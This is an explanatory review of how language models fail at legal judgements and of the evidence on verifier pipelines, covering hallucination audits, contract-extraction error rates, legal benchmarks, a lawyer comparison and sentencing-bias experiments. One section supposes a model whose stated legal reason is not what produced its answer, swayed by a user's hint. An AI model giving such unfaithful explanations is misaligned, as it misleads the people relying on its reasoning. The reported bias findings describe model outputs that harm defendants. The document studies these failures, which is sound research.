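# Language models in high-stakes legal judgement: the failures of single models and the evidence on pipelines with verifier agents

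## What a legal judgement asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer system that has learned from a vast body of text to continue the text it receives. Lawyers, companies and public agencies use such models for legal work. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into five areas: legal research, litigation, regulatory compliance, advice and transactions, and office administration. Much of this work is searching, summarising and drafting. A more demanding use is to ask the model for the judgement itself, which means deciding what a body of law requires given a set of facts.

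Some of those judgements are high-stakes: a wrong answer can deprive someone of money, status or liberty, and may be hard to undo. An error in an asylum case can send a person back to the people they fled. A sentencing error can add years to a prison term. A benefits office can wrongly cut off a household's income or demand back money the household spent long ago, and a compliance officer who wrongly clears a transaction can expose a company to a fine.

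Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and systems that help judges apply the law to facts. Sentencing has no separate entry, but systems that help judges decide sentences seem to fall under the entry on courts. The list does not include a company's checks on its own compliance. For many of the listed systems, the obligations begin only on 2 December 2027, after a delay that EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, attributes largely to pressure from industry and Germany. In the United States, OMB, the president's budget office, told federal agencies in April 2025 to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The label can apply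 even when a human oversees the decision.

### Four steps and a bag of groceries

Law students learn to set out a legal analysis in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). The issue is the legal question that the facts raise. The rule is the statute, regulation or precedent that governs it, including any exceptions. Application means checking whether the facts meet each of the rule's conditions, and the conclusion is the outcome. Researchers test language models on similar steps. According to *From single-agent to multi-agent* (2025), a review of legal AI systems, the widely used test collection LegalBench has separate categories for spotting issues, recalling rules, applying them and drawing conclusions.

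*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that debate legal questions, uses a test that pairs articles of the Japanese Civil Code with a statement that is either right or wrong. In one sample question, which needs all four steps, a person under adult guardianship buys daily necessities without the guardian's consent, and the model must decide whether the guardian may cancel the contract.

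Under Article 9 of Japan's Civil Code, a contract or other legal act by an adult ward "may be revoked", except for purchases of daily necessities and other acts of day-to-day life. The wording is from Japanese Law Translation's *Civil Code (Part I, Part II and Part III)*, the government's English version. An adult ward is someone whom a family court has placed under guardianship because a mental disorder or disability leaves them constantly unable to appreciate their own situation. Lawyers call a contract that can be revoked in this way voidable. It stands until someone with the right to cancel it does so, whereas a void contract has no effect from the start.

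The next step is to apply the rule to the facts. The buyer is a ward and the purchase is a contract, so the main clause makes the purchase voidable. But groceries are daily necessities, so the exception applies. The conclusion is that the guardian cannot cancel the purchase.

The wording could mislead a reader in two ways. The missing consent sounds decisive but is irrelevant, because Article 9 does not mention consent. Consent is a condition in Article 5, on minors, and in Article 13, on people under a lighter form of protection called curatorship. The issue is also narrower than whether the contract is valid. Validity also depends on Article 3-2, which makes an act void if the person lacked mental capacity at the moment of acting, and whose text contains no exception for groceries.

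Suppose a model replies that the guardian cannot cancel because the ward was lucid that day. The outcome is correct, but the reason is wrong, because lucidity is not a condition in Article 9. If the ward bought a car on a lucid day, Article 9 would let the guardian cancel the purchase, but the model's reasoning would not. Giving a legal ground means committing to the same reasoning in other cases. The losing party also has to attack that ground on appeal, and a person who receives the wrong reasons will argue against the wrong point. Yes-or-no tests do not measure the quality of the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' questions are balanced between the two answers, so guessing scores about 50%, and a lucky guess earns the same mark as a reasoned answer.

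Article 9 will soon provide a real example of this problem. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* reported that the Japanese parliament voted on 17 June 2026 to merge the three existing types of protection into one, under which a court sets an assistant's powers case by case. According to the Ministry of Justice's summary, 法務省's *民法等の一部を改正する法律（令和８年法律第４５号）* (2026), the change will take effect within two and a half years of 24 June 2026, and existing guardianships can continue broadly under the present rules. The lawyer 渡邉 (2026), writing for bank staff in *成年後見制度の「補助」への一元化と保管証書遺言の創設*, calculates the latest start date as 23 December 2028 and explains the new Articles 9 and 10. They replace the rule that everything is voidable except acts of daily life with a list of important property transactions that a court can make voidable, and daily necessities stay exempt. A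 model that applied today's Article 9 to a newly protected person in 2029 would therefore correctly conclude that a grocery purchase is not voidable, but it would be relying on a repealed rule. It would wrongly treat a purchase as voidable if it was neither everyday nor on the list.

### What each failure looks like

A model might cite "Article 9-2" of the Code as allowing the guardian to cancel any purchase above 5,000 yen, when the Code has no such article. This failure is called fabricated authority. It is the best known because lawyers have filed invented citations in court, and the easiest to expose because anyone can look up the article.

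A missed exception is harder to spot. The model cites the real Article 9 and correctly reports that a ward's acts are voidable, but leaves out the exception and reaches the wrong verdict. This error is misapplied authority. Nguyen and colleagues show the same error with Article 102, under which nobody can cancel an agent's act on the ground that the agent had restricted capacity, unless the agent was acting as legal representative for another such person. The question described that exceptional case, but a single model applied the main clause and gave the wrong answer in all three runs, even though it had been given the article's text. Researchers use "hallucination" for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as law or fact, and they disagree on whether an error like this one counts.

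A model can misread the facts of a case even when it states the law correctly. For example, the file may record that the buyer is under curatorship, but the model treats the buyer as a ward. Or a receipt may list rice, tea and a 400,000-yen massage chair, and the model classifies all three as groceries. The model's reasoning may then be sound but rest on the wrong facts.

The last failure is an unfaithful explanation, in which the stated reasoning does not reflect what produced the answer. Suppose the model answers "no, because Article 9 exempts daily necessities". That answer is correct, but the model would have said "no" whatever the ward had bought, because the user's message hinted that the guardian was being unreasonable. Reading the answer would not reveal this, so one has to change the facts and ask again. If the ward buys a car instead, a model that really relied on the exemption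 should switch to "yes".

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

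P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

A model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers each time it is asked. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, which is why models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and why an early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of the answer.

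Training can make valid inferences very likely, and strong models reason correctly through long problems. But the procedure has no separate step that tests whether the conclusion follows. The model produces valid and invalid arguments by the same process and in the same confident prose. For example, the incorrect sentence "The guardian may cancel, because an adult ward's acts are voidable" reads as smoothly as the correct one and is shorter.

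Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer that would have persuaded many human readers. Article 136(2) of the Code lets a party waive the benefit of a deadline, provided that the waiver does not harm the other side. The test statement was that the party *cannot* waive the benefit if the waiver would do harm. Three agents, all running on a weak model, answered "yes" because they took this to be a restatement of the exception. The correct answer is "no", because the article limits the effect of a waiver but does not forbid it.

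Retrieval means fetching legal texts and giving them to the model before it answers. A model's internal settings stop changing when training ends, so they don't include later amendments. Liu and colleagues say that retrieval moves authority from those settings to sources that someone can inspect. For the grocery question, retrieval makes the model less likely to invent an Article 9-2 and gives it the text of the exemption.

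Retrieval does less to prevent the other failures. The model that missed the exception in Article 102 had the full article. Retrieval can also deliver the wrong text, such as Article 13 instead of Article 9, or the current version of Article 9 for a dispute in 2029. Liu and colleagues describe systems that check jurisdiction and date for this reason. Even with the right text, a model may lack the knowledge it needs. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, most of the questions that no method answered correctly required legal knowledge that the supplied articles did not contain.

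### Three ways to split the work

A single model, with or without search tools, goes from the question to the verdict with no separate component checking it. A pipeline divides the task among several model calls or programs. An agent is a call, or series of calls, with its own role and instructions, and its backbone is the language model it runs on. Several agents often share one backbone.

One way to divide the task is by reasoning step, with one agent framing the issue, another finding the rule and a third applying it. Liu and colleagues describe two systems of roughly this design, MALR and ChatLaw, which handle legal theory, facts and synthesis separately. Each stage produces an intermediate result that a person can inspect, but errors carry over from one stage to the next.

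Developers can instead divide the work by role, as a courtroom does. In the grocery case, an advocate for the guardian would argue from the main clause of Article 9, an advocate for the shop would argue from the exception, and an adjudicator would choose between them. Developers hope that an agent told to argue the shop's side will raise the proviso that a single model skips. Debate is a related but looser design, in which several agents answer independently, receive one another's arguments, and revise their answers over one or more rounds. The system then decides the verdict by vote or continues the debate until enough agents agree. The agents need not take opposite sides. Nguyen and colleagues gave theirs different expert personas and told them to assess each other's arguments neutrally.

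The finest division is by claim. A program or agent splits a draft answer into individual statements and sends each one to be checked against its source. For example, "Article 9 exempts daily necessities" is checked against the statute, and "the ward bought rice" is checked against the receipt.

Unlike these methods, self-consistency does not divide the work. The software puts the whole question to one model several times and takes the majority answer, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. On Article 102, where all three runs were wrong, a majority vote would have confirmed the error. Self-consistency is still an important alternative to debate, because it also uses extra computation and is far simpler to build. *From single-agent to multi-agent* lists the drawbacks of the more elaborate systems: agents have to communicate, their outputs are hard to keep consistent, and more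 parts can fail.

### Kinds of verifier

Splitting the task creates points where the work can be checked, and a verifier is whatever does the checking. The simplest verifier is the same model in the same context. After the model writes a draft, the software adds an instruction to review it. The draft's reasoning is still part of the input, so a misreading of Article 9 that affected the draft can also affect the review.

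Developers can have the same model check a claim in a fresh context that contains only the article, the facts and the claim. The earlier wording then no longer influences the model, but its training still does, so a model that habitually overlooks provisos may do so again. A different model offers more independence, though how much depends on how similar its training was to the first model's. In their debates, where every agent shared a backbone, Nguyen and colleagues saw the limit of relying on one model. On questions that needed knowledge the backbone lacked, the agents reached the same wrong conclusion without any useful disagreement.

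Unlike a language model, a database returns nothing for Article 9-2 every time, however plausible the citation looks. Programs can also compare a quotation with the official text or confirm which version was in force, and some of the systems in Liu and colleagues' survey translate statutes into formal logic so that a solver can test the result. But someone must still decide what "daily necessities" means, and whether a massage chair is one, before a program can apply the term.

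A human lawyer can in principle catch any error visible in the text or the case file, and Liu and colleagues describe the human as the final arbiter who carries legal accountability. But lawyers are slow and expensive, and fluent prose can mislead them as it can any other reader.

Any of these checks can also introduce errors. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, three agents answered correctly, but one then raised a mistaken objection and all three changed to the wrong answer. A verifier therefore has two error rates, one for bad claims it accepts and one for good claims it rejects.

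### The groceries go through a pipeline

Consider a simple pipeline for the guardian's question:

1. A fact agent receives the case file and writes a summary: the buyer is an adult ward, she bought rice and vegetables, the guardian did not consent.
2. A program fetches Article 9 in the version in force on the date of purchase.
3. A reasoning agent receives the summary and the article, and drafts an answer.
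4. Another agent cuts the draft into claims: the buyer is an adult ward; Article 9 makes a ward's acts voidable; Article 9 exempts daily necessities; rice and vegetables are daily necessities; so the guardian cannot cancel.
5. A program confirms that the article exists and that the quotations match. A second model, in a fresh context, marks each claim as supported or unsupported.
6. A lawyer reviews anything marked unsupported and signs the result.

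If the draft cites Article 9-2, the program in step 5 stops it. That is the easy case.

If the draft leaves out the exception in Article 9, its claims are that the buyer is a ward, that Article 9 makes a ward's acts voidable, that buying groceries is such an act, and that the guardian may therefore cancel the purchase. Each of the first three is supported. Checking claim by claim detects false statements, but the error here is an omission. The verifier will catch it only if the final inference is also checked as a claim and the verifier receives the whole of Article 9, not just the sentence the draft quoted.

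A verifier needs the original documents to catch a misread file. If the fact agent reduces a receipt for rice and a massage chair to "groceries", a verifier that works from this summary will approve every later step, because each step is correct given the summary.

An unfaithful explanation passes every check in this pipeline because its claims are true and its inference is valid, so the lawyer signs. Only rerunning the model with different facts could show that the exemption had nothing to do with the answer, and the pipeline does not include that step.

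### The kinds of evidence

Whether real pipelines do better than this imaginary one is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in several ways. Benchmark audits give single models a fixed set of questions and measure how often, and in what way, they answer those questions wrongly. Experiments that change one detail, such as a name or a hint, can show that something legally irrelevant changes the verdict or that a stated reason did not produce it. Mathematical work on splitting and checking shows what would follow if certain assumptions held, for instance that two checkers err independently.

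Head-to-head trials show whether a pipeline beats a single model, but usually not which component is responsible. To find out, researchers run ablations, which remove one component and measure the change. They also retest on new questions to see whether the gain holds. Comparisons with lawyers show how closely a verifier's approvals match expert opinion, including its false-accept rate, the rate at which it approves claims it should have rejected. Studies of databases, programs and statistical thresholds show which errors an automatic check can reliably stop and how many good answers it also blocks. Records from courts, arbitration and public agencies show what has gone wrong in actual use, but not how often, because unnoticed errors can't be counted.

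## Benchmark audits of what single models get wrong

The number of errors a benchmark audit finds depends on what the researchers count as an error, and the first two large audits of legal hallucination defined errors differently.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, without search tools, on specific questions about US federal court cases. Some questions were simple, such as whether a named case exists or who wrote the opinion. Others required the model to understand a case, such as what the court held or whether two decisions agree. Answers inconsistent with the legal facts counted as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Because the models had to answer from memory, much of this audit measured recall of case law, which retrieval can supply.

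*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) is a preregistered test of three legal products that use retrieval, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had promised lawyers "hallucination-free" legal citations, and its competitors had made similar promises. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source does not support. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

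The two audits used different questions and different definitions of hallucination, so the fall from 58% to 17–33% does not measure the effect of retrieval. Magesh and Surani count a true statement that cites the wrong case as a hallucination, but Dahl and colleagues do not. The fair comparison is between the products and GPT-4 within the second audit, where the products did better, but by much less than advertised. The models in both audits are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date.

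### Short questions

Legal professionals designed the 162 tasks in *LegalBench* (2023). On *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard of current systems run by the model-testing company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 led on 13 October 2026 with 88.56%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scores 62.43% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46%. Recent gains are small. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 87.03%, about 1.5 points below the October 2026 leader.

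*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, sorts the collection's 162 tasks by type of reasoning. Of these, 118 involve interpreting a text, such as a contract clause, and only 12 involve drawing a legal conclusion from facts. Most of the tasks are classification, in which the model picks a label. A score of 88% therefore does not mean that the model would decide 88 cases in 100 correctly.

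Some of the remaining errors may also be disagreements with the answer key. In one sample question, the models had to identify where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe "notice requirements". The key gives Rule 4, which governs the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, and mentioned Rule 4 as a further source. Vals AI marked this wrong because it considered the question to be implicitly about notice of a suit, though a lawyer might have asked which notice was meant.

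### The same contracts, a harder question

Thirty-eight of the LegalBench tasks come from CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 41 types of clause. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) used the same contracts for a more demanding test. Each model received the full text of a contract and the list of clause types, and for each type had to return the operative text, including any exceptions and conditions, or report that the contract had no such clause. Because the model had the whole contract, neither missing knowledge nor a failed search could explain an error.

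Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each went through all the contracts three times. The full count would be 510 × 41 × 3 = 62,730 judgements per model, but a few contracts produced incomplete output, so the total across the four models was 249,252.

The models were fairly good at saying whether a clause was there. They were right 86% to 89% of the time, in the same region as the 77% to 87% that three of them score on LegalBench. The trouble lay in what they said the clause contained. An LLM grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each correctly detected clause with the experts' text and labelled it supported or contradicted. Yadav and Gurugubelli's main hallucination rate is

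content error rate = contradicted clauses ÷ correctly detected clauses

and it came to between 50.9% and 56.5% for all four models. On that average, a buyer would have little reason to prefer one model to another.

The results differ when the clauses are grouped by what a reader has to verify. Numeric clauses (5 of the 41 types) include liability caps and minimum purchases. Obligation clauses (27 types) cover, for example, non-compete promises, licences and insurance. Factual clauses (3 types) give the title, the parties and the governing law, and temporal clauses (6 types) give dates and periods. The table shows each group's content error rate in per cent, with the Risk Direction Index in the last column.

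| Model | All | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 | −0.024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 44.3 | 29.7 | +0.161 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 29.0 | −0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 | −0.190 |

An average error rate near 52% combines a rate of 65–74% on amounts and obligations with one of 29–35% on dates. The average also depends on the mix of clauses, so a set of contracts with more dates would lower every model's average even if no model had improved. The average understates how often models err on what a company has promised to do and the maximum sum for which it is liable.

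Obligations are harder partly because they have more parts. A date is usually a single value that the model can copy, while a promise to indemnify has a verb ("shall" or "may"), events that trigger it, exceptions and a limited scope, and losing any of these changes the promise. Error rates within the obligation group ranged from 42.7% for clauses on ending a contract at will to 88.6% for services owed after it ends, so even the lowest was above the temporal average.

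Yadav and Gurugubelli explain the errors on numeric clauses differently. They think the models were trained on so many caps of $5 million or $10 million that they give the familiar figure instead of the one in the contract. They infer this because the error rate stayed high even though the instructions described each numeric clause in detail. But those instructions were mostly about what kind of clause qualifies, which helps a model find a cap but does little to help it copy the figure. A better test would be to change the sum in a contract and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

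Overall accuracy also concealed how often a model missed clauses that were present. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest detection accuracy, 89.0%, and was the least likely to report a clause that did not exist, largely because it often answered "not present". The published rates imply that this is the right answer in about two-thirds of cases, so a model that gives it often will score well. When a contract did contain a numeric clause, Llama missed it 52.8% of the time, and it found and correctly reported only 12.1% of these clauses.

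The reliability of these percentages depends on the grader, which was instructed to mark an answer wrong for any difference in an amount, a date, a "must" or "may", or an exception. That is defensible in law, where each of those details can decide a case, but it puts a clause with one missing qualifier in the same category as an invented one. The grader was also given only the clause's name, the model's text and the experts' text, not the contract. A model could therefore be marked wrong for quoting a genuine exception from another page that the experts had left out of their excerpt. No expert checked a sample of the grader's labels. The differences between clause groups are large and appear in all four models, so they are probably real, but it would be too strong to conclude that half of what these models extract is false.

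### Adding conditions and dropping them

The grader also labelled the type of each error, and two of its labels have a direction. "Missing condition" means that the model left out a qualifier, and "extra condition" means that it added one. Yadav and Gurugubelli combine them in the Risk Direction Index:

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) ÷ 100

Here p_extra and p_missing are the percentages of contradicted clauses with each label. The index is +1 if every error adds a condition and −1 if every error drops one.

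GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B have almost the same average error rate, 51.8% and 52.1%, but their indices are +0.161 and −0.202 because GPT-5.2 more often adds conditions and Qwen3-32B more often omits them. Of every 100 contradicted clauses from GPT-5.2, 21 had an extra condition and about 5, calculated from the index, were missing one. For Qwen3-32B, between 3 and 4 had an extra condition and about 24 were missing one. The average error rate counts both kinds of error alike, so it does not show this difference.

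Omitting a term and inventing one mislead the reader in different ways. If a contract bars a former employee from competing within 50 miles and the model omits the distance, the employer believes that the ban applies everywhere. If a contract has no cap on damages and the model reports one, the client believes that its losses are capped. In the grocery example, the model also omits a condition, the exception for daily necessities.

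Yadav and Gurugubelli consider a positive index safer for compliance work because a reviewer can see an added condition and strike it out, whereas nothing on the page draws attention to an omission. This holds only if someone checks the addition against the contract. They themselves describe an invented liability cap that a client relies on for months.

The index covers a minority of the errors, because between 62% and 71% of the contradicted clauses carried the label "scope", which has no direction. An index near zero can mean that a model's additions and omissions balance or that it makes few of either. The 95% interval runs from +0.151 to +0.170 for GPT-5.2 and from −0.212 to −0.193 for Qwen3-32B, so the gap between them is far larger than chance would produce. Those intervals measure sampling noise and would not reveal a bias in the grader. If some of GPT-5.2's "extra" conditions were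 real ones that the experts' excerpts omitted, its positive index would partly reflect that it quoted more fully than the experts did. Yadav and Gurugubelli then used these error profiles to tune a debate pipeline.

### Whole pieces of legal work

Newer audits give models longer assignments and grade the results against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests single models with search tools on questions that practising US lawyers wrote. In one question, a haulage company wants to stop paying rent on two refrigerated trailers it leased from a finance company, after the compressors failed and the manufacturer went bankrupt. The model has to find Virginia's rules on finance leases and work out who bears the risk of the bankruptcy. It can search case law and the web for up to three hours.

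An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every item in its rubric, which has about nine items on average. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 116 of 208 unpublished questions correct (55.77%), and the next three models each had 115. Progress has been fast, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores 20.67%. On LegalBench, an older test, Gemini 3.1 Pro is within about a point of the leader, so LegalBench scores no longer distinguish models that differ greatly in research ability.

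Models struggled most with conflicting authority. On questions that required them to reconcile several sources, such as courts that disagree, the success rate across all models was 20.7%, against 28.4% overall, and every model did worse on these questions than on the rest. On questions about whether a rule is still good law, the success rate was 27.3%, barely below the overall rate. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, tests models on statutes as they stood on particular dates, and the version of the text also had only a modest effect on scores. Supplying any legal text at all mattered more, but it added only 0.8 to 2.4 points. On average, then, outdated law is a smaller problem than conflicting law, though it can still decide an individual case.

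Scores fall further when the task is to produce a finished document. Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote 120 unpublished tasks of this kind, in which an agent might read the contracts of a takeover target and report on which of them a change of owner would affect. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon satisfied 96.3% of the individual criteria in November 2026 but completed only 27.08% of the tasks without missing one. The two figures are compatible. If a task had 35 criteria and a model met each with a probability of 0.963, independently of the others, it would meet them all with a probability of

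0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27

"96% right" and "73% of documents defective" both accurately describe the same work. Which figure matters depends on whether someone will find the missing point before anyone acts on the document. Vals AI argues that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations, defined as statements that fail the grader's check against the task's source documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the highest score, 20.8%. It meets 94.4% of the criteria and produces 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria, 96.0%, but produces 1.68 material hallucinations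 per task and scores 8.9%.

These figures separate missed requirements from hallucinations (invented or distorted content), which a single score would combine. Astra for Law fails about four tasks in five. Hallucinations can explain only a few of those failures, so nearly all of them come from missed requirements. Hallucinations are now rare in the best models, but other models still put more than one serious hallucination into a typical document.

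*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) audited models' legal reasoning on 500 tasks from qualified lawyers, who wrote a scoring rubric for each. The rubrics deducted points for harmful or irrelevant statements. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the full set and 0.37 on the harder half. The second score is low partly because the researchers built that half from the tasks on which the tested models did worst. Common failures included wrong legal judgements and correct conclusions that rested on incomplete or opaque reasoning.

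In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the facts, the legal issue and the side to support, and had them write the reasoning section of a US appellate decision. Most of the systems were commercial research agents, such as GPT-4o Deep Research and o3 with search. Experienced lawyers and paralegals checked the citations and arguments. They found an invalid argument in more than 60% of the outputs and an irrelevant citation in more than 53%.

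The systems did worse when they had to argue against the court. On a scale from 0 to 4, the validity of GPT-4o Deep Research's arguments averaged 3.08 when it defended the court's actual decision and 2.25 when it defended the losing side. The losing side may have had the weaker case, or, since the original opinions were online, the system could have found the court's reasoning and followed it. Han and colleagues then deleted one fact from the case and forbade the system to cite the original opinion or reuse its approach. Validity fell to 2.65 when they deleted the most important fact and to 2.69 when they deleted the least important. If the missing fact had caused the drop, deleting the least important one should have lowered validity less. The restrictions are a likelier cause, which suggests that the system had been relying on the court's reasoning.

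Language models graded most of the tests in this section, but lawyers and paralegals graded Han and colleagues' results. The better audits checked their graders against experts. On the research questions, Vals AI's grader agreed with the majority vote of three experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the average human reviewer. Akyürek and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two best candidate graders reached about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. A grader of this quality can stand in for one lawyer, but lawyers often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *NitiBench+* warns that a model cannot fully replace an expert on a fine or borderline point of law.

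### Models against lawyers

None of those scores shows that a lawyer would do better. The best direct comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR*. In July 2025, lawyers from a US law firm and four AI products answered the same 200 research questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authority for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

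All four products scored higher than the lawyers, both overall (74% to 78%, against 69%) and on each of the three criteria. One of the four was ChatGPT with web search, a general-purpose system with no legal database. Its answers were 80% accurate, the same as the average for the specialised products. The AI average was higher than the lawyers' score on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. On the questions where the lawyers scored higher, their average lead was 9 points.

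This is strong evidence that a language model without a separate verifier can do at least as well as a professional. It dates from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

According to the news report *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the study included none of the market-leading legal research products, and Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. These objections weaken any ranking of products, but they do less to explain why a general chatbot would outscore lawyers under blind grading.

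A better objection is that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have left out elements that the reference answers contained. They received fewer zeros than the AI products and more partial marks, so part of their deficit may come from brevity, which a client might have welcomed. The lawyers also could not ask follow-up questions, and each question indicated the jurisdiction to search, which removed a step at which a careful researcher has an advantage. They still did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer called for context, judgement or a comparison of several jurisdictions. That fits the later finding that models perform worst on conflicting authority.

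The Legal Research Bench and Harvey leaderboards include no scores for lawyers. A lawyer who wrote concise answers could easily miss one item in nine and fail the question, so it is unclear whether 56% is above or below what a competent junior lawyer would score under the same rule.

A model that does well on one kind of legal task may do less well on another. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, most strong models scored higher on questions from the judicial examination than on consultations, in which a client gives a long, untidy account of a problem. The top general-purpose models also outperformed most models built for law, probably because the legal models were older and smaller.

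### Contested law, missing facts and the cost of an error

Because an answer key needs a settled answer to each question, lawyers who write benchmarks tend to choose points on which they can agree. But competent lawyers often disagree about the cases that reach a court. A yes-or-no key gives no credit for an answer that says the law is unsettled and sets out what depends on it, even though that would be a useful answer to a contested question. Han and colleagues avoided the need for an agreed outcome by grading the argument instead, but their human graders agreed least on whether an argument was valid.

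*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that someone has already done a lawyer's work on benchmark questions before the model sees them, by picking out the relevant facts and framing a clear issue. A high score may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well the model will serve a lawyer, who does the same work for her own client. Nobody has established how the score relates to the help that people who represent themselves would get. A tenant may not mention the date on an eviction notice because she does not know that it matters, so the model has to ask for it. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), 23 models also met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people with civil legal problems to local services, though they did better at explaining the law.

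Finally, most scores give every error the same weight. If a model makes errors of type i at a rate rᵢ, and each one costs the person affected cᵢ, the expected cost is

r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + r₃c₃ + …

An error rate gives every error the same weight, even when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose two models each decide 1,000 asylum claims and get 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. The first wrongly refuses 90 people and wrongly accepts 10, and the second does the reverse. If a wrongful acceptance does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does 20, the first model causes 1,810 units of harm and the second 290. Rubric weights and the Risk Direction Index partly record such differences, but neither measures how much an error harms the person who suffers it.

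Error rates are uncertain for the decisions with the highest stakes, such as asylum claims. The Legal Research Bench test set has 11 immigration questions. The best models answered six correctly, and one more correct answer would raise their score by nine percentage points. Eleven questions are too few to estimate how often a model would be wrong about an asylum claim, let alone whether it would tend to err for or against the applicant.

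## Experiments on bias, instability and unfaithful explanations

Researchers can test whether a model is biased against one kind of applicant without knowing the correct verdict. They copy a case file, change one legally irrelevant detail, and have the model decide both versions. If the verdicts differ, the model has treated like cases differently.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the standard that a fair model would meet: whenever two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, the output stays the same. A common measure of failure is the flip rate:

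flip rate = pairs with two different verdicts ÷ all pairs

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tests models on pairs of profiles that differ only in the defendant's stated race. A program writes short profiles of American defendants from the records of COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Each profile gives the defendant's age, past offences and current charge. The program then makes a copy that swaps "White" for "Non-White" and changes nothing else. Letting models reason in writing before they answered resolved some biases but created more.

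Some pairs of cases will get different verdicts by chance, so a changed verdict alone doesn't show bias. Suppose ten verdicts change when a male defendant becomes female. The model is erratic if five become milder and five harsher, but probably biased if all ten become milder.

### Who the defendant is

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built a test called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. A survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of language models' fairness in judicial use. The researchers replaced the sentence that stated a fact, such as the defendant's sex, with an alternative. They varied 65 characteristics with 161 possible values in total, which makes 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 case files. Some characteristics describe the defendant or victim, such as ethnicity, education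 and wealth, and others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases where Chinese law makes the characteristic relevant, as it does a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

Each model then set a prison term for each version, and Hu and colleagues estimated the effect of each change with a regression:

ln(months + 1) = γ + α × (changed value) + (effect of the individual judgment) + error

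The term for the individual judgment ensures that each case is compared only with its own copies, so a theft is never compared with a robbery. The coefficient α measures the shift. If α were 0.05 for defendants with a rural household registration, their sentences would be about 5% longer than those of otherwise identical urban defendants.

With the models' randomness set to its minimum, changing a characteristic changed the sentence in an average of 15% or 18% of judgments (the paper gives both figures). To separate bias from noise, Hu and colleagues counted how many of 96 comparisons per model reached statistical significance. At a 5% threshold, about five would do so by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The calculation treats the 96 comparisons as independent, which is doubtful because they reuse the same judgments, but the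 pattern recurs in nearly every model.

The models generally gave women shorter sentences where sex made a difference, and rural defendants tended to get longer ones where household registration did. Both patterns match earlier research on human decision-makers. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models and the victim's age in only one.

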